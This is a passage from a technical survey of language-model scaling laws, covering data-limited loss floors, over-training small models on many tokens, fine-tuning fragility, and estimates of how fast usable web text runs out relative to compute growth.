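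Related work derives a data term without assuming separate skills. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Hutter argued in 2021 that if item frequencies follow a power law, loss follows a power law in data, even for a learner with infinite memory, which corresponds to the unlimited model size in premise 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. In a chain of theorems, it derives the slowing growth of vocabulary in longer texts, then the declining amount of new information per token, and finally a scaling law for prediction. But the final theorem doesn't predict the exponents seen in practice.

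Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do predict exponents, using a different mechanism. In their theory, more text lets a model make use of words further back. The influence of a token on a later one weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−b. Any estimate of that influence from D tokens contains random noise of about 1 / √D. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance at which the signal sinks below the noise, and setting the two equal gives

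n ∝ D^(1/(2b)).

Additional context also has diminishing value. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks as n^−g. Setting n to the usable distance gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−g/(2b)). Both b and g can be measured from a text collection, so the prediction has no constants to fit to the learning curves.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, giving a predicted data exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured g = 0.265 and b = 0.94, giving 0.141. They then trained small transformers from scratch on varying amounts of each text, with model size and compute large enough not to limit performance, and the losses fell at rates consistent with the predictions. Doubling the distance over which a model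 can use context takes 2^(2b) times as much text, about 3.4 times for the stories and 3.7 for the articles.

In this theory, E is the uncertainty that remains when a model makes full use of all the preceding text. The floor is the uncertainty that remains when the model can use only the context whose influence can be distinguished from the noise in its training data, and enlarging the model does not reduce that noise.

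The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism applies to models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. They also do not regard the limit as absolute. On a simple artificial language, earlier work found that convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detector at every position, could learn from less data than transformers. If something similar works for natural language, a different architecture would lower the floor without new text.

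### When model size and text interact

Because the Chinchilla law adds its two terms, it predicts the same benefit from more text at every model size. Xu and colleagues tested this with five model sizes (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and four amounts of text (100 to 400 million unique tokens). For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small).

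The performance gap between models trained on the smaller corpora and those trained on the largest one widened as the models grew. Training on less text does little harm to a small model, which lacks the capacity to learn much from additional text, but it does more harm to a large model, which could have used that text. Enlarging a model therefore helps less when text is scarce.

To describe this, Xu and colleagues propose a law they call SoftQ:

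L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

With unlimited text, the excess loss falls as N^−α. With an unlimited model, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)), the rate derived from the theory of rare skills. The constant ρ sets how sharply the law changes between these two regimes. When ρ is 1, the law reduces to the Quanta law, an earlier formula derived from the same theory.

The next table compares the laws' root-mean-square prediction errors, in nats. The held-out column gives each law's error on the results for 400 million tokens after it was fitted only to the results for smaller amounts. Muennighoff and colleagues designed their law for repeated text.

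| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Held-out results | Results from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ has the same number of constants as the Chinchilla law, so its advantage does not come from extra flexibility. It also fits another group's experiments, which makes it less likely that the interaction is an artifact of one set-up.

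Premise 1 still holds under the new formula. As the number of parameters N grows without limit, the loss predicted by the fitted law approaches 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. For 100 million tokens this limit is about 3.31 nats, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters had already reached 3.34. Enlarging that model without limit would therefore reduce its loss by less than 0.04 nats, whereas doubling the text would lower the limit itself by about 0.25 nats.

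The gradual flattening in the worked example is less certain. When ρ is high, the scarcer input almost entirely determines the loss. A developer enlarging a model on fixed text would then see nearly normal gains until the text became the scarcer input, and very small gains after that. The additive law spreads the same slowdown over several orders of magnitude. A developer who hasn't yet seen a slowdown could be further from it under SoftQ, but would have less warning.

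SoftQ can't be used to determine where frontier models stand. Its constants were fitted over a fourfold range of data, and 15 trillion tokens is 37,500 times the largest amount in the experiments. Extrapolated to 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a floor of 0.98 nats, far below either estimate of E in the Chinchilla law. Differences in texts and tokenizers are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

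### A law in which a model can be too large

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object to the Chinchilla law on other grounds. It doesn't distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones, and it has no way to represent overfitting, because a larger model always lowers the predicted loss. It also predicts an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing, although a model that has learned nothing can simply give every token the same probability. Their law keeps the loss between E and the loss of such a model, L₀:

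L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / D^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

The first term of h accounts for a model that is too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting. L is the lowest held-out loss during a run, so the law already assumes that the developer stops training before the loss rises again.

With unlimited training on fixed text, the middle term disappears. Enlarging the model then lowers the first term and raises the third, so there is a best size:

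N* = (αa × U^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger model has a higher loss, however much compute is used. The loss at N* is the lowest achievable for a given U, and it falls towards E as U grows. A developer would therefore stop gaining from a larger model at a finite size, whereas under the Chinchilla law and SoftQ, enlarging the model always brings some gain, however small.

Bryant and Liu refitted their law to five published sets of language model runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and the repeated-data runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. They held back the runs with the most unique data and predicted their loss from the rest. On the Chinchilla runs, the typical error was about 0.8 percent of the loss, compared with 2.7 percent for the Chinchilla law. On the repeated-data runs, it was about 5 percent, compared with 11 percent. The new law has eight fitted constants and the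 Chinchilla law has five, but extra constants do not by themselves improve predictions of runs left out of the fit.

The evidence for a best model size is weaker than the evidence for a floor. The constants for the repeated-data runs imply a best size of about 130 million parameters for 100 million unique tokens. But the tuned models of Xu and colleagues kept improving as they grew to 1.4 billion parameters on that much text. The texts differed, but so did the training. Muennighoff and colleagues kept weight decay at the usual 0.1, while Xu and colleagues raised it to 3.2 for their largest model. Bryant and Liu note that the constants depend on such choices. In their own language experiment, on TinyStories, γ was only 0.03, so the overfitting term barely depended on model size and acted much like an ordinary data term.

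The same caution applies to larger corpora. The repeated-data runs used at most 178 billion unique tokens, and stronger weight decay would probably increase the best model size. For 15 trillion tokens, the constants from those runs give a best size of about 700 billion parameters, less than twice the starting model in the worked example. If that estimate were right, the developer would already have little to gain from enlarging the model.

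The overfitting term is hard to estimate from single-pass runs, because the number of unique tokens equals the number processed. When Bryant and Liu fitted their law to the Chinchilla runs, this term acted as a second data term that fell slowly, and the estimate of E dropped. The table compares four fits to largely the same runs. The last column shows the drop in loss predicted by each fit for the 400-billion-parameter model if its text grew from 15 trillion tokens to an unlimited supply.

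| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | Gain from unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, five poorly fitting runs included | 1.89 | 0.014 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main refit | 1.82 | 0.032 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 1.69 | 0.072 |
| Bryant and Liu | 1.46 | 0.24 |

The lower the estimate of E, the more of the remaining loss the fit attributes to missing text. Over the range of these runs, a constant is hard to distinguish from a slowly falling data term, and Bryant and Liu's 95 percent interval for E runs from 0.42 to 1.88. In the worked example, the first tenfold increase in compute on fixed text reduced the loss by about 0.024 nats. Unlimited text would reduce it by less than that under the first fit in the table and by about ten times as much under the last.

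## Over-training: small models on very many tokens

A developer can also keep the model small and train it on far more text than the compute-optimal split calls for. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the usual 20. Meta put the compute-optimal amount for a model this size at about 200 billion tokens in its announcement of the model.

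*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) calls the ratio D / N the token multiplier, M, and defines over-training as training at a multiplier above the compute-optimal one. The term describes only how a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens, so it implies neither overfitting nor repeated data. An over-trained model usually keeps improving on held-out text. Llama 3 8B is over-trained whether or not any of its text was repeated, while the 16-epoch run by Kim and colleagues repeated all of its text but came to only 11 tokens per parameter.

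### Paying for use as well as training

Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The same compute could have trained a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, and with the refitted Chinchilla constants its predicted loss would have been 1.97 nats instead of 2.02. Developers accept the higher loss because training is only part of the cost. Whenever a finished model reads or writes a token, it performs about 2N operations, so the larger model would be almost ten times as expensive to run. If users send and receive D_inf tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is

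6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, look for the cheapest way to reach a given loss when both parts count. Applying the Chinchilla law to their problem gives a condition much like the one for training alone:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β × (1 + D_inf / (3D))

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero and the condition reduces to the usual one. The 3 appears because a training token takes three times as much compute as a served one. When users process three times as many tokens as the model trained on, the right-hand side doubles. The developer should then train a smaller model, which raises the model-size term in the loss, and offset that increase by training on more text. The equations have no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solve them numerically.

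Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text would reach the same loss with 28 percent less total compute. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which already imply 52 tokens per parameter at 30 billion parameters. With the refitted constants, the best choice is a model with about 11.6 billion parameters trained on 2.45 trillion tokens, or 211 tokens per parameter. It would use about 43 percent less total compute than the 30-billion-parameter model but need about four times as much text.

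Counting operations understates the advantage of a small model if chips sit partly idle while generating text. Sardana and colleagues assume that generation, which produces one token at a time, uses 1 percent of a chip's capacity, compared with 50 percent in training. For a model that matches the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and processes 2 trillion tokens in use, the Chinchilla recipe takes 1.3 percent more compute than the compute-minimising choice, but costs 36 percent more money than the cost-minimising one. A developer who used chips better during generation would save less by over-training.

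The same arithmetic gives a rough break-even point for Llama 3 8B. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss equals that of a compute-optimal model with 33 billion parameters, which would take less than a fifth as much compute to train. Training the smaller model took an extra 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but it saves about 50 billion FLOP on each token served. Over-training therefore reduces total compute after the model has served about 12 trillion tokens, or 41 billion requests of 285 tokens, the average length that Sardana and colleagues take from real conversations.

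Before training a model, a developer has to estimate how much it will be used. Sardana and colleagues also assume that models with equal loss will be used equally, although a smaller model answers faster and may be used more.

### The floor set by model size

Over-training has a limit that mirrors the data-limited floor. If N stays constant while D grows without limit, the data term of the Chinchilla law disappears and the loss approaches

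L = E + A / N^α.

With the refitted constants, this floor is 1.990 nats for a model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more and more fresh text with a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

| Tokens for the 8-billion model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss, 8-billion model | Predicted loss, compute-optimal model |
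|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 25 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.144 | 2.143 |
| 2 trillion | 250 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 2.056 | 2.034 |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.022 | 1.968 |
| 150 trillion | 18,750 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.004 | 1.917 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.990 | 1.817 |

At 15 trillion tokens, the model's loss is only 0.032 nats above the floor it would approach with unlimited text. Ten times as much text would close a little over half of that gap. A developer who used the same extra compute to scale model size and text optimally would reduce loss by almost three times as much. More text therefore cannot sustain gains indefinitely unless the model grows too.

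The law also implies that over-training can shrink a model only so far. At the compute-optimal split, the data term is α / β times the model-size term, so the whole excess loss is 1 + α / β times the model-size term. A smaller model can match that loss only if its own model-size term is no larger than this total. Its size must therefore be at least

N × (1 + α / β)^(−1/α),

which is about one seventh of N with the refitted constants. An 8-billion-parameter model could never match a compute-optimal model larger than about 55 billion parameters, however much text it processed. Sardana and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Harm de Vries that put the smallest workable substitute at about 30 percent of the original size.

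### How well small runs predict over-trained ones

The Chinchilla runs mostly had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so these calculations extrapolate a long way. Gadre and colleagues tested how far one can extrapolate. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They left out any run that would have exhausted its dataset.

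They assumed that α and β are equal, which lets the law be rewritten in terms of compute and the multiplier. Since N is √(C / 6M) and D is √(CM / 6),

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η,

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. For a given multiplier, everything in the brackets is constant. Over-training therefore raises the excess loss by a fixed factor but does not change how fast the excess falls as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, runs at different multipliers should form parallel lines, and from M = 20 upwards they did. At a multiplier of 5, the results no longer followed the trend.

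Gadre and colleagues then fitted the formula to five small runs. Four had a multiplier of 20, and the fifth was an 11-million-parameter model with a multiplier of 320. They used the fit to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a multiplier of 640, to within 0.7 percent. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The 0.7 percent is a share of the total loss, some of which training cannot remove, so the error is a larger share of the loss that training can still remove.

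They also predicted the average error rate on 17 question-answering and language tasks, after including a larger training run in the fit. The prediction for the over-trained model was off by 3.6 percent of the true value. Error rates on individual tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the prediction was off by 26 percent for a compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same text.

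Sardana and colleagues tested higher ratios, training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any text. Only the smallest model reached 10,000, and the next smallest stopped at 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, as did errors on a broad set of tasks. They conclude that there is no evidence for a critical model size, but the experiment could hardly have revealed one. Under the refitted law, a model with 150 million parameters would still be about 0.07 nats above its loss floor after 1.5 trillion tokens, and the last doubling of text would have lowered its loss by about 0.02 nats, which is enough to be visible.

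Their results do cast doubt on the exact form of the law. When they fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more text would help at extreme ratios. Adding longer runs flattened the fitted curves, and none of the fits described the longest runs of the smallest model well. Gadre and colleagues got better predictions partly because their five runs already included one at 320 tokens per parameter, so the run they predicted, at 640, was only double that ratio. If extra tokens help less than the law predicts, Llama 3 8B matches a compute-optimal model with fewer than 33 billion parameters, and it needs more use to break even.

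### Fine-tuning an over-trained model

Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefits of over-training survive the later stages of development. One such stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a model with a longer pre-training run can be worse after fine-tuning than one with a shorter run, even though it was better before. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

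Springer and colleagues' main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. They fine-tuned these copies on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, using the learning rate that gave each copy the best result on instruction following. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens beat the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3 percent lower than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. It did no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pre-training brought no benefit that survived fine-tuning.

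The harm depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues trained the same copies to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving their scores. But the models with longer pre-training also forgot more of their earlier abilities, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss outweighed the gain from the extra pre-training.

All these copies came from a single run, so those saved later also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. At first the improvement from additional text exceeded the additional damage, but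 later the damage grew faster. The loss after adding noise therefore fell and then rose as pre-training grew longer, and it started rising earlier when the noise was stronger.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. When fine-tuned at the same learning rate, models pre-trained for longer forgot more of what they had learned about ordinary web text. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pre-training eventually led to worse prediction of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks tested (mathematics, code and two kinds of text classification), and to worse performance on the new task itself for two. A lower learning rate could delay the decline, but the model then learned the new task less well.

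One explanation of the turning point uses a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise can disturb each learned feature. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has width d, this adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss. Learning a feature therefore raises the loss overall when σ is below 2dγ². Since later features are weaker, training eventually reaches this point if the noise is strong enough. The theory predicts the same kind of decline for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from pre-training and nothing restrains the changes to the weights.

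This theory leaves out most of a language model's complexity, and Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B declined beyond about 2,500, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to decline. Llama 3 8B's ratio is between these two, but its size and training differ from both.

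Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest that the number of tokens is not the whole cause. They also found that models forget more when fine-tuned from copies saved later in pre-training, but they attribute this to the falling learning rate. Their explanation relies on sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to climb until it reaches about 2 / η. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so the model can settle at a sharper minimum, where later changes to its weights raise the loss more.

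Rofin and colleagues studied two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose learning rate was held constant until near the end of training and then lowered. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as the number of tokens grew, and rose rapidly once the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Their account also has to fit the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, in which every model finished with a learning rate of zero but those trained on more text were still more fragile. The two findings may be compatible, because longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates.

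*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) independently found that longer pre-training can make language models less stable under fine-tuning. However, some of its evidence comes from models trained on the same text about 100 times, and for those models the effects of over-training and repetition are hard to separate.

If the falling learning rate or the abrupt change of task causes much of the damage, developers can limit it without training on less text. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still teaches the new task. They found that lower rates preserved more of the original abilities at the same fine-tuning loss in four models with 1 billion parameters, but they did not measure how well the models did on new examples of the fine-tuning task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage to OLMo-1B when developers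 move gradually from pre-training to instruction data, or keep mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes pre-training, using an algorithm that steers models away from narrow valleys in the loss. It tested this on models of 20 to 150 million parameters, with up to 3,200 tokens per parameter.

### Sampling a small model many times

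Over-training becomes more attractive if a model can attempt each problem several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose model size, training tokens and the number of attempts together in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They measure success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has a 65 percent chance over ten attempts. It can therefore beat a model ten times as large that succeeds half the time but has only enough compute for one attempt.

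Their first law adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of pass@k on a task, averaged over its questions, rather than the loss on general text. The developer has a training budget C = 6ND and a separate budget for use, C_inf = 2Nk, so k is C_inf / (2N). Making the model larger now has two costs, because it leaves fewer training tokens and fewer attempts. At the best size,

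α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β + γ × G / k^γ.

The additional term on the right shifts the optimum towards a smaller model trained on more text, as including expected use did in Sardana and colleagues' calculation.

Their second law predicts pass@k directly and allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of success per attempt on half the questions and no chance on the rest, so its average chance is 10 percent. If every question had a 10 percent chance, ten attempts would solve 65 percent of them. This model solves only 45 percent, because more attempts do not help with the impossible half. Roberts and colleagues therefore model the spread of success probabilities across questions and let that spread change with the predicted loss.

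They fitted both laws to 85 models that Porian and colleagues had trained, then used them to predict the results of 21 over-trained models of their own. The first law was off by 2.8 percent on average and the second by 8.4 percent. Both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. Under both laws, the recommended ratio was far above 20 tokens per parameter.

In a direct comparison that does not depend on either law, the best over-trained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. Each model was trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and both had equal compute for answering. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, succeeded on 49.9 percent of the questions with about 27 attempts at each. A model with 455 million parameters, trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, succeeded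 on 27.3 percent with about two attempts at each.

Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat, consistent with the finding that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune, but small over-trained models still performed best. This result is compatible with that of Springer and colleagues, who compared models of the same size to see whether additional pre-training helped. Roberts and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal compute, and tested them on the fine-tuning task rather than on abilities they might have lost.

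All the models in this study had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and several scores were tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the over-trained model scored 0.14 percent before fine-tuning, against 0.07 percent for the model it was compared with. Pass@k also gives credit for a correct answer among the k attempts even if nobody can tell which one it is. The results therefore apply best where answers are easy to check, as with computer code that has to pass a test. A developer who needs one reliable answer gains less from a small model's many attempts.

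### The demand for text

Over-training is now common among models with published weights. Data from the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) show that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Part of this rise reflects the move to mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 484 and 15.5, respectively. Such models have a higher compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters than dense models, so not all of the additional text is over-training. The trend is clearer among dense models. Llama 2 70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter in 2023, and Llama 3 70B on 214 a year later. The largest models have stayed closer to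 the optimum. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the 405-billion-parameter version, trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter, as approximately compute-optimal.

A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and 80 trillion at a ratio of 200, more than five times what Meta used for Llama 3. Training it on 80 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute-optimal model trained with the same compute would have about 1.3 trillion parameters and need only 25 trillion tokens. Raising the ratio tenfold therefore multiplies the text needed by ten if model size is fixed, and by about three if compute is fixed.

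Over-training makes the shortage of new text arrive sooner, but it also leaves developers room to improve their models after that. A developer who has trained only an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens could train a 750-billion-parameter model on the same text, at 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted law predicts that the loss would fall from 2.02 to 1.88 nats, but training the model and serving each token would both take about 94 times as much compute.

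## Growth of compute and the supply of text

Premise 2 is that compute grows faster than the supply of text. Testing it requires knowing how much usable text exists, how fast that amount grows, and how fast developers' need for text grows. Nobody measures these quantities directly, so researchers infer them from search engines, web archives and developers' descriptions of their training runs.

### Estimating the stock of public text

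Kim and colleagues took their figure for the growth of web text from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The team, mostly from Epoch AI, revised the paper thoroughly in 2024. The figures here come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

They first estimated how many pages Google indexes from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears on one in 1,000 pages of a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it. Google's index would then hold about 250 billion pages. They combined such estimates for 100 words, from very common to rare, and got a central figure of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

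An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open training sets derive. A token corresponds to about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each factor gave a median of 510 trillion. The method is sensitive to where the Google result counts come from, because those that Villalobos and colleagues retrieved through Google's programming interface were about twice as high as those on the ordinary search page.

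For their second method, they used user statistics for the major platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then used the growth in internet users to add up the contributions of all earlier years. This total includes private platforms that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound on the amount of text on the indexed web.

| Source | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95 percent interval |
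|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, private platforms included | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, in text equivalents | 300 | not estimated |
| Video, in text equivalents | 1,350 | not estimated |

Much of the indexed web is advertising, boilerplate and other text that adds little to a model's performance. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. The lower figure comes from an experiment in which a model did best when trained on the top tenth of a Common Crawl sample, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth.

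Villalobos and colleagues then adjust their estimate upwards to account for training on the same data more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated that training for several epochs can raise effective data by a factor of 3 to 15 at most. Since the highest values would take a very wasteful number of epochs, Villalobos and colleagues cap the factor at 5.

In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Rough midpoints give nearly the same figure. If a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is usable, the number of unique usable tokens, U, is about 100 trillion, and multiplying by three for repetition gives about 300 trillion. The 300 trillion is therefore an estimate of effective data, and adding the benefit of repeated epochs to it would count that benefit twice.

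### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One starts from 10 trillion tokens, a typical size for the largest training sets at the time, and assumes that training sets keep growing at their historical rate, which they measured at 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand passes 300 trillion tokens after 3.9 years, in 2028.

The other starts from projected compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × D becomes C = 0.3 × D², so

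D = √(C / 0.3).

Compute-optimal training with 5 × 10^28 FLOP takes about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole stock of text at roughly this scale, after the stock has grown slightly. Their median date is 2028, and their summary gives an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Over-training with five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would bring the date forward to 2027.

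The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, although Fortune (2024), reporting on the revision, gave the predicted date as 2026. The 2022 forecast assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which left only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The revision raised that estimate fivefold because carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections did, and by another factor of two to five because models could be trained usefully on the same text for several epochs.

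The first forecast was wrong because it underestimated how much text developers could use, and the second could be wrong for the same reason. But raising the estimate of the stock about 30-fold moved the predicted date by only four years, because demand was growing so fast.

### Current growth rates

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which matches the rate Kim and colleagues cite. For frontier language models, growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Fourfold is therefore a cautious figure for these models in recent years.

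Assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year may be less cautious for the years ahead. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so training runs can keep growing fourfold only by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI expects them to stop getting longer around 2027, when the longest would reach nine months and a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold.

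These figures also cover all training, and pre-training's share of it is shrinking. Epoch AI notes that developers now spend heavily on later stages of training, and according to some reports they will soon spend as much on those stages as on pre-training. If the later stages grew from almost nothing to half of training compute over three years, fivefold annual growth in training compute would mean about fourfold annual growth in pre-training compute.

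Kim and colleagues cite 3 percent annual growth in web text, which is a fairly low estimate. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 0 to 10 percent because their evidence conflicts. The amount of text on an average page and the number of internet users each grow by 2 to 4 percent a year. But Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits its size. In August 2024 Epoch AI projected that the indexed web would grow by 50 percent by 2030, or about 7 percent a year.

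Common Crawl's archives don't establish how fast the supply of web text is growing. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites them as evidence that web data grows roughly linearly, which would mean that its percentage growth rate falls each year. But if every crawl fetches the same number of pages, the archives grow linearly however fast the web is growing, and Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) both report 2.1 billion pages. The February crawl found 626 million new addresses and the June crawl 479 million, but these counts don't measure how much text is newly published, because a page can be years old when the crawler first finds it. Common Crawl attributes changes in crawl size to its starting lists, its scheduling and technical problems.

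The uncertainty about web text hardly affects the premise, because text grows far more slowly than the compute-optimal need for it whether the rate is 4 or 10 percent a year. That need doubles each year if compute grows fourfold and rises 2.2-fold if compute grows fivefold. Even if growth in compute slowed to match the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, the need for text would rise by 58 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that raising the web's growth from 10 to 20 percent a year for a decade would offset only about one year's growth in training sets.

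Estimates of how fast training sets have grown differ more. Besides the 2.4-fold figure from 2024, Epoch AI has published 2.7-fold a year for frontier language models and 3.7-fold for language models in general, a broader sample that includes very small models from as early as 2010. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, an increase of about 2.6-fold a year, which supports the lower figures. All of these rates exceed the square root of the growth in compute, as one would expect while developers were moving from too little text per parameter to over-training.

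### What developers of open models have disclosed

The leading American companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but developers of open models often do. The 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI, and the DeepSeek-V4 figure comes from DeepSeek's report.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
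| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 14 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

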